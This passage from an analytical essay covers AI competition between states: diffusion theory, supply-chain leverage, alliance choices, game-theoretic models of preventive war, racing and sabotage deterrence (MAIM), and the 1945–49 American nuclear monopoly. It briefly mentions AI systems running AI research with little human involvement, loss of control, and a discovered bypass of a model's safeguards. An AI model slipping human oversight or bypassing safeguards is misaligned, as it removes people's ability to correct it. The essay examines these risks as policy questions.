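Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the main historical reason to doubt that a head start matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised around them, usually over decades. In his account, the state that gains most is the one that spreads the technology most widely, which depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can put it to use than on having a few brilliant inventors. He rejects the view that a state rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits.

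Ding supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's early rise more to the spread of machinery across many trades than to its dominance in cotton textiles. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to its wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts and its larger supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and American firms adopted computers more widely. The cases fit his theory well, but there are only three, and each has other possible explanations. Japan, for example, had a severe financial crash at the start of the 1990s.

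If AI follows the same pattern, a rival could invent less than the leader and still gain more. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that the United States and China won't necessarily benefit most economically from the present race, because labour markets, public finances and social readiness matter as much as having the best models. China's government has set vague but ambitious targets for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

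One reply to Ding is that AI may speed up its own adoption. A shortage of skilled workers slowed earlier technologies such as electricity, but an AI system that can do an engineer's work could supply the missing skills. Forethought imagines American AI systems instructing workers in Germany on how to make robots with the factories and machines they already have. Adoption that took decades in Ding's historical cases could then take years. Construction would still take time. According to Sytsma's sources, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years, though AI-run construction might be faster.

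But an AI that teaches German workers also spreads the leader's technology abroad, the objection Davidson takes most seriously. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreigners, who would end up with much of the new machinery. Rivals could also copy the technology without permission, by training models on the output of American ones or taking apart robots they have bought. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to imitate just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

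Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if its government made a large, coordinated effort that included blocking profitable sales by its own companies. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends existing chip controls against authoritarian states. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrecy would become much easier if AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and foreign spies would have no one to recruit. This might protect the research, but it wouldn't protect a product once the company had sold it. Stokes evidently thinks copying would remain possible, since he advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

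Fast adoption therefore makes 30% growth more believable, but it also makes it more likely that other countries will reach 30% soon afterwards. The leader pulls far ahead only if AI spreads much faster inside its borders than across them. That might happen for a while with I. J. Good's self-improving machine, but probably not with a product that every foreign firm wants to buy.

### Dependence and counter-leverage

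An AI lead would affect several parts of a rival's economy. Its exporters could lose customers to firms whose AI-designed products were better or cheaper. Investors would have reason to move their money to the economy with higher returns, as they do in the version of Sytsma's model where investment responds quickly. Skilled people might move there too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps with the United States in talent, models and applications all stemmed from its shortage of computing power. A laboratory short of computing power can run fewer experiments, which makes it less attractive to researchers and limits how many it can develop.

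The rival could also come to depend on foreign models and chips, which the leader can withhold. The leader's leverage depends on what each side supplies to the other. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, uses market shares to score the United States, its partners and China from 0 to 4 on eight layers of the technology that AI needs. The partners include the rest of the G7, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Mexico, Norway and Israel.

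| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The United States alone scores barely higher than China on semiconductors. The West's strength in chips belongs mostly to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so Washington can use it only with their cooperation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips as China's Huawei and SMIC have for theirs. Three companies, two Korean and one American, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. Foreign suppliers also sell about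 three-quarters of the chipmaking equipment China buys, and those machines would eventually fail without servicing.

The scores measure leverage imperfectly. China's high score for models partly reflects how many people use them, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023 on a widely used index of capability. Market share also doesn't show how hard a supplier would be to replace. A country can switch AI models in days, but it can't replace a mine or a chip factory that quickly.

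China's strongest counter-leverage is in minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and a new rare-earth mine elsewhere takes about eight years to open. Goujon and colleagues give the example of germanium, which is used in the cores of fibre-optic cables. AI data centres need enormous amounts of this cable, and China produces about 79% of the world's germanium. A germanium shortage could therefore delay American projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even though the germanium industry is tiny.

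Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley calculated that replacing all the Chinese parts in a version of Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. This matters because the growth argument depends on robots for physical labour. China's share of industrial robot exports has also more than doubled since 2020, so trailing in AI models hasn't yet stopped it from expanding in that market.

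China's advantage in electricity is less useful for now. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have enough spare power by 2030 to run 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. But Huawei's leading system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so the equivalent figure with Huawei's hardware is about 110 gigawatts, and China would still have to make the chips.

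A leader determined to outgrow everyone could try to do without foreign suppliers. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, so the leader's share of world output stays the same, at more than half. He thinks the leader might accept this because fast growth would soon make up the loss. Recovery would take more than four years at 30% growth a year, which is a long time for an elected government, but less than seven weeks if output doubled every month. The rival's control of minerals would therefore restrain the slower-growing leader far more than the faster one. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one, but it would also give the rival years to reduce its own dependence.

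A rival can also become dependent in a way that it can't escape by finding another supplier. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said China was under "one-way transparency" after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. The United States could see weaknesses in Chinese systems that China couldn't. China would have to build a comparable model or get access to one, and its companies would be at risk until it did.

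### Alignment, hedging and balancing

Third states affect the economic outcome because they supply many of the chips, workers and customers. If a bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, whether it reaches that share depends on which states join it. A third state can align with the leader, hedge by keeping useful ties with both sides, or balance by joining others to limit the stronger side's power.

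Access to computing is the leader's best inducement to other countries, because a country that wants a large data centre soon has few other suppliers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%. Goujon and colleagues judge that only the United States can currently supply such computing to world markets at scale, and that Chinese cloud companies will have little capacity to compete abroad before 2030. The US government has used this position, for instance by tying trade deals to cooperation with its export controls.

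But the same dependence gives it a reason to be careful. Segal points out that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing in a dispute over taxes or regulation. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, because the discovery of a way around its safeguards had led to an export-control shutdown. According to Goujon and colleagues, this strengthened foreign calls for "sovereign AI", AI that a country controls itself. Many of the countries making these calls are interested in Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers and which no one can later take back. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31% for American ones.

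A small lead gives a country limited leverage, because a threat to withdraw the best model is not very strong if a free one is nearly as good and only a few months behind. The threat would be much stronger if the leader had the only system that could design new medicines or defend a power grid. Even then, a nuclear-armed state could refuse the most extreme demands, and a non-nuclear one might seek an armed protector. Hardware is harder to replace than a model subscription, which may be why both Washington and Beijing want to sell whole packages of chips, networks and applications.

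Some governments are already hedging in telecommunications. India increasingly buys network equipment from non-Chinese suppliers, yet it has signalled that it will follow China in assigning a key band of radio frequencies to mobile networks. Brazil and several EU countries have signalled the same, while the United States has reserved the band for Wi-Fi. These governments were making separate decisions about price, security and industrial policy, not necessarily choosing a side, so a forecast that sorted them into two camps would get some of those decisions wrong.

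Balancing is harder because it requires the middle powers to build something together. Segal says the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the technology, such as chips, energy or talent, and that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it. He isn't sure that AI sovereignty is achievable. If AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, and building them still takes colossal amounts of energy and capital, he expects the middle powers will never catch up. Their prospects are better under Ding's theory, but only if they can keep buying or copying the technology they want to spread.

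Goujon and colleagues think that separate national projects would be expensive mistakes. Each would be too small to run efficiently, and governments might accept Chinese money and components to build them and end up more dependent than before. They recommend that the United States and its partners specialise, pool their demand and agree on a joint response to economic coercion. They propose a coalition aimed at China, but pooling would also help middle powers bargain with Washington. The Netherlands or South Korea can threaten to withhold something that American AI companies need, but most countries would have to offer a large market, spare electricity or valuable data instead. A country without any of these would still face job losses and AI-assisted crime, whether or not it had access to the best models.

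Partners might also worry that their allies would exclude them after the bloc won. Forethought describes 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, after which 26 of the winners can do the same to the remaining 25. A country invited into an American-led bloc could reasonably wonder whether it would be among the 26. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or commitments enforced by AI, might hold such a bloc together. But ideology seems a weak guarantee for the smaller members, and nobody has shown that AI can enforce a promise between states, so allies could face the same commitment problem as rivals.

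A coalition built mainly to limit a rival's markets may do little against a fast-moving leader. Sytsma tested a policy he calls ecosystem containment, in which the follower persuades other countries to restrict the leader's technology once the leader is five times richer. Even the strong version prevented a hundredfold gap in less than 1% of runs with self-reinforcing AI progress, and in 19% of the few extreme runs without such progress. A policy that both cut off the leader's hardware and slowed its research did better, succeeding in 12% of runs with self-reinforcing progress and 93% of the few extreme runs without it. Acting earlier helped, especially against self-reinforcing progress.

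A third state would have to choose a side without knowing how close either power was to AGI. Stokes divides the future into phases in which both powers are pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, or both do. A state loses least by hedging while both are still pursuing AGI, but hedging becomes risky if one succeeds and starts rewarding early supporters. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe it. He advises Washington to offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy and to avoid unnecessary limits on their choices. A government unsure whether the American lead will last would then give up less by siding with the United States.

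## Formal models of how a rival responds

Game theorists have formalized the commitment problem. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some division of the disputed goods that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason governments sometimes fight anyway is that a rising state can't bind itself to keep its current terms once it is stronger. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power can therefore cause a war even when both sides know each other's strength perfectly.

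### When a declining state attacks

Suppose two states are dividing a stake worth 1, which might be territory, trade or political independence. The declining state would win a war today with probability q1 and a war after the power shift with probability q2. A war would settle the dispute for good, and the declining state's losses from fighting would equal a share c of the stake. The declining state gives weight d to what happens after the shift and 1 − d to what happens before it.

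If the declining state fights now, it can expect q1 − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is the whole stake until the shift, which is worth 1 − d. After that the rising state has to concede only enough to make a war not worth starting. That amount is q2 − c, or nothing at all if c is larger than q2. The declining state therefore attacks if

q1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q2 − c)

If q1 = 0.5, d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, attacking now is worth 0.4. If q2 is 0.1, waiting is worth at most 0.1, and the state attacks. If q2 is 0.45, waiting is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, and the state doesn't attack.

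Both states would do better with a permanent even split than with war. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1, each can expect 0.4 from fighting, compared with 0.5 from the split. But once q2 had fallen to 0.1, the rising state could take everything without a fight, and the declining state can foresee this. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preventive War* explains that the two would reach a settlement after the shift, since war would still reduce both states' payoffs. The declining state attacks beforehand because it expects that settlement to be very bad for it.

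| Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | The state attacks if q2 is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 or more | 0.1 or less | never |

When the cost of war is low, then, a fall of seven percentage points in a state's chance of winning is enough to start a war, and that is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 has almost no effect on this threshold, because the state's bargaining power after the shift also depends on the threat of a costly war. But at 0.4, the state stays at peace however far its chances are about to fall, because attacking is worth no more than holding the whole stake until the shift. A nuclear war could easily cost more than the entire stake. A covert cyberattack would cost far less, but it probably wouldn't settle anything permanently, as war does in this model.

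Timing enters the model through d, which is higher when the shift is closer. If the shift is weeks away, almost everything the state cares about comes after it, and no concession beforehand is worth much. When d is 0.99, the state attacks unless the cost of war is at least 0.49, but when d is 0.6, it doesn't attack even if the cost is only 0.1. A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore more dangerous than an equal gain that arrives slowly. Jack Levy, a political scientist who has written on preventive war since the 1980s, similarly considers shifts that carry a rival across a threshold especially dangerous.

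An outside enforcer could solve the problem by punishing a state that broke its word. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a Ukrainian ceasefire without security guarantees, which Russia could break a few years later to take more land, and later do the same again. Delaney thinks the main penalty for breaking a treaty is that other countries cut back trade and military cooperation. A state with a decisive AI lead would have much less reason to fear that penalty.

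### Hidden and uncertain shifts

This simple version takes the shift in power as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), let the rising state choose whether to invest in it. If its rival can see the investment and could attack with tolerable losses, the threat of attack deters the investment, and there is neither a power shift nor a war. If the rising state might be able to hide the investment, it may take the risk of investing in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion, sometimes when the rising state has not invested.

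In the worked example, a small suspicion could be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose war still costs 0.1, the feared shift would reduce q2 to 0.1, and the declining state would keep its present bargaining strength, worth 0.4, if no shift came. It then attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a shift is above one in six. A government that attacked at that threshold would be wrong five times out of six. If war cost 0.3, the chance would have to exceed 44%. Under uncertainty, then, a higher cost of war gradually raises the level of suspicion needed for an attack, instead of ruling out an attack at a single cutoff.

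Katzke and Futerman list three situations in which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power conflict: its adversaries don't understand how important superintelligence is, they don't know about the project, or they believe they can win the race themselves. In the first two, the rival doesn't foresee a shift in power, and in the third it doesn't expect to be the loser. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. A large lead would end the third situation, because the rival would no longer believe it could win.

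Better information should prevent some mistaken attacks. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because each side would know what to expect. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself is the danger because hurried developers cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives his worry some formal support. It models teams that trade safety for speed, and finds that knowing more about one another's capabilities could make them take more risks. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to skimp on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examine how changing what the racers know could help them cooperate. Better information could therefore reduce the risk of an attack while raising the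 risk of an accident, and no single model covers both effects well.

### The RAND framework for preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) turns this theory into four variables to check in a real case. The newsletter Import AI quotes them.

The first is the kind of power shift that leaders expect. Burdette and Demelash judge preventive attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the benefit of being first to last. In the equation, these beliefs lower q2 and raise d.

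Their second variable is how well the available preventive strategies would work. An attack that wrecks a data centre but leaves the researchers and the model weights intact might delay the shift by only a few months. The equation treats a victory as permanent, so it overstates what such an attack would achieve. The third variable is cost, which differs greatly between sabotage, a missile strike and an invasion, so a single value of c for "attack" can be misleading.

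The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In the equation, the stronger state always takes as much as it can. If the declining state thought its rival might show restraint and leave it with its present share, the calculation would be the same as for an uncertain shift. At a cost of 0.1, the declining state would still attack if it put the chance of exploitation above one in six. Patell and Guest argue for demonstrations of American restraint with this kind of threshold in mind. They think reassurance would be very hard if adversaries were confident both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it would use it to trample them. They think it more realistic that adversaries would be unsure, in which case modest reassurance might keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

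Using three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely to begin as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The retitled version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, states the finding in terms of "preventive attacks", a wider category that can include strikes short of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly describes the reverse, with sabotage by the state that is behind. The equation suggests one reason why the leader might be more tempted to attack. Suppose war costs 0.5, and a leader with AGI has a 90% chance of winning now but only a 50% chance once its rival catches up. Attacking is worth 0.4 to the leader and waiting at most 0.1, so it attacks. A state with even odds today wouldn't, because its expected gain from war at that cost is zero. A nuclear-armed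 rival could still push the leader's costs far above 0.5.

Because the result depends so heavily on belief, Import AI points out that briefing leaders on how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them that an attack is worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of preventive war while it lasted. They think this could change if a rival's AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

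RAND researchers have generally doubted that AI would lead to a major war. In an article that RAND summarises, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak describe six ways AI could cause one and explain why it probably won't. Fearon's 2025 chapter also concludes that AI wonder weapons and an upheaval in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify preemptive attacks.

Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups, each of which changes a different term of the equation. Hardening or hiding AI facilities makes an attack less likely to succeed. Threatening retaliation increases the harm the attacker expects to suffer. Sharing technology or accepting inspections makes waiting more attractive. The threat of retaliation is least effective against sabotage, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it.

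### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the temptation to attack could keep the peace, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. Every state would expect this, so none would try. The sabotage would escalate in steps from covert interference to strikes on data centres. They present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and partly as something governments should work to maintain.

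Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A state that launches a nuclear war can lose its cities, while a state whose bid for AI dominance fails might lose only the project. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 if its project were wrecked. Its rivals would have to be able to stop the project more than 83% of the time to deter it. If the loss from failure were 1,000, as it might be in a nuclear exchange, a 10% chance of being stopped would be enough. MAIM therefore requires either sabotage that almost always works or a credible threat of something much worse than sabotage.

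In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that rivals could provide either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Attacking only a few would be easier but might not stop the project. A large attack would probably provoke retaliation, and a leader who expected that might decide not to attack at all.

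The same essay expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for a strike. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the gap between the two countries matters, not which of them reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week earlier. A rival would therefore have to predict that a small gap was about to become a huge one. Striking too early would start a conflict over an ordinary model, but if the rival waited for proof, the leader might already be able to protect itself. A state that thought it could get through this vulnerable period quickly would have a reason to hurry and to hide its work, which is the opposite of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

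Hendrycks and colleagues respond to some of these criticisms. They argue that large AI projects need enormous data centres, and that spies can learn a good deal about what goes on inside them. They most want rivals to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement. They also want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use AI-assisted inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded to the criticisms again in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines.

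The point about imperfect information is reasonable, and nuclear deterrence has ambiguities too. But being able to see a rival's data centres is of limited help, because satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a similar point about arms control in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, they argue, inspectors would have to look deep into a rival's commercial and military secrets. The RAND objection about hundreds of targets is weaker if the dangerous project depends on one or two exceptional sites, but it gets stronger as computing spreads out and developers keep backups elsewhere.

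Some of the critics propose making an AI lead less frightening instead of threatening to end it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. This amounts to raising q2. A state that expects it can defend itself after the shift has less reason to attack before it, and it doesn't have to trust its rival's promises or guess when a project becomes dangerous. However, the defences would have to work against weapons that don't exist yet.

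### Games of racing and sabotage

A rival that rules out an attack still has to decide how fast to develop its own AI. Three recent models of an AGI race reach different conclusions about this, mainly because their assumptions differ.

| Model | What each side chooses | Main assumptions | Equilibrium | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Cautious or accelerated development | One side will get AGI; if either accelerates, both suffer the same expected harm | Both accelerate, or both match whatever the other does | The gain from accelerating compared with the shared harm |
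| Root | Cooperation or sabotage, in the basic game | The United States and China choose once | Both sabotage | Growing shared risks, which can make cooperation possible |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | When to deploy AGI | The race has begun; the loser gets almost nothing; ruin hits both equally | Both deploy too early | How little the loser gets |

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the winner a payoff A and the loser a smaller payoff B. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is below one-half. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected harm H on both, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. (They use the letter c for this harm, which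 stands for the cost of war in the earlier equation.) A country whose rival is cautious gains from accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > H

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. The payoffs then look like this:

| | H = 10 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 46 for it, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

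When the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they end up with 50 each when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. When the harm is 30, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious will be cautious too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will also accelerate, because it gets 30 by accelerating and only 14 by holding back. This is a coordination game, and to reach the better outcome the two countries need some way to check on each other.

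Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until it does, each country collects interim returns from ordinary AI. In the version where countries fix their pace at the start, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to come soon and cautious development brings higher returns in the meantime. The second condition may not hold, because a company that releases better models sooner will often earn more. If a country that accelerates alone gains one extra unit per round and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the shared harm has to exceed 17 before caution is stable. If the chance of arrival is only 10%, the harm has to exceed 25, because the temptation to accelerate lasts longer. A more distant AGI therefore makes caution easier to sustain only if cautious development brings higher interim returns, or if countries can detect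 cheating and punish it by accelerating in later rounds.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the players more hostile options. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each player does better by adopting a policy of sabotage, whatever the other does. In the basic game, both therefore adopt the policy and end up poorer than if they had cooperated. This is much gloomier than MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep states from bidding for dominance. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes existential and other systemic risks that accumulate over time.

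David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which even an enormous shared risk does not reduce the incentive to deploy first. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it and nothing to its rival, and any deployment has a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 300. Leaving aside the cost of development, a country that deploys first can expect 50 − 150 = −100. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −150. Deploying has a bad expected outcome, but it is still 50 better than waiting. If the loss from a catastrophe is 3,000 instead, the two figures become −1,450 and −1,500. The difference is still 50 because both figures include the same expected loss from catastrophe.

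Tan calls the range of conditions in which countries deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because a rational developer with no rivals would need a larger prize to go ahead, while a racing developer would not. Tan concludes that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race. His model has two solutions. Someone could make the deploying country liable for twice the loss that the catastrophe causes one player, or the winner could commit in advance to share the prize. Both look hard to arrange between governments, because no court could collect such a penalty from a superpower and a promise to share the prize brings back the commitment problem.

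Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it seems. In the coordination game, a country whose rival is already accelerating gains 16 by accelerating as well, whether the harm is 30 or 3,000, because the harm cancels out as it does in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose caution before the race begins, while Tan starts with the race under way and assumes that the rival will go ahead. A frightening accident could therefore make restraint stable if it happened early and both governments drew the same lesson from it, but it might have no effect once each was sure the other wouldn't stop.

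The cancellation also fails if waiting makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose that by waiting, a country gives its rival time for more safety work, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40%. If catastrophe means a loss of 300, deploying first is still better, with an expected value of −100 against −120 for waiting. If it means a loss of 3,000, waiting is much better, at −1,200 against −1,450, so a large enough catastrophe does deter the country from deploying first. Tan's result assumes that one side's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger and that the loser gets almost nothing. The second assumption is the same disputed claim about decisive advantage that advocates of racing make.

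### From the direction of an effect to its probability

Models like these are useful for working out the direction of a change's effect. In the commitment problem, attack becomes less attractive as the cost of war rises or as the declining state's future prospects improve, and more attractive as the shift gets closer. This holds for any values of q1, q2, c and d, provided the model's basic assumptions are right, so it gives a government some guidance even if it doesn't know the true values. Other results reverse under different assumptions. For example, repeated play can support cooperation in the game by Abraham and colleagues, but it makes the conflict worse in Root's.

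None of the models gives the probability that China or the United States would attack. Nobody has measured q2 for a country facing a superintelligent rival, and small errors can reverse the answer. In the first example, with q2 at 0.1, the state attacks if the cost is 0.39 but not if it is 0.41. Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the range of costs the analyst chooses. If the analyst treats all costs from 0.1 to 1 as equally likely, the state attacks in a third of cases. If the range stops at 0.7, it attacks in half of them. Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely is a judgement about three scenarios. A better test of it would be how often states have attacked rivals' weapons programmes when they had similar reasons to.

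## Historical cases of a technological lead

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the motive for preventive war that the models describe. It alone had nuclear weapons, it expected the Soviet Union to build them, and a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would be much harder to fight or threaten. It didn't attack, and it won few concessions. Other states have reacted to smaller leads in battleships, missile defence and precision weapons. Historians know far more about these episodes than anyone can know about a future AI race, so they can often say where events departed from the expected chain.

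### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The official count comes from a 1990s Department of Energy fact sheet, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

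| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield in megatons, official count | Bombs, higher series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The official count is probably more reliable, because the government compiled it from its own records. In both counts, though, the arsenal became large only near the end of the monopoly. In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. By the official count, they didn't have 123 until 1949.

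The bombs weren't ready to use either. David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), described the mid-1948 force as about 50 unassembled bombs and some 30 B-29 bombers able to carry them. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one bomb.

Almost nobody knew how small the American nuclear stockpile was. In a 1949 speech reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon had written most of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, and he said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The secrecy may have made the American monopoly more frightening than the true number would have.

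American planners doubted that the bomb could win a war. They thought the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions and overrun most of Western Europe in about 45 days, although the political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that such estimates greatly exaggerated the strength of Stalin's army. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but it didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its army to stop advancing.

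### Soviet conduct up to the Berlin blockade

Stalin responded mainly by copying the bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima he put Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD security ministry, in charge of a crash programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had already given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that espionage saved the programme one or two years.

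In 1946 Stalin told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. His government rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia. Stalin did sometimes retreat, as when Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946 after American pressure and an Iranian promise of oil. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one.

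Stalin took his biggest risk in June 1948, when he blockaded West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain, though these planes couldn't carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transports, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. The American atomic monopoly didn't deter him from starting the blockade, but it may have discouraged him from escalating.

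Holloway concluded that the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look intimidated. Someone in 1945 could have predicted either effect, but predicting which would be stronger in a particular crisis would have been much harder.

### Why there was no preventive war

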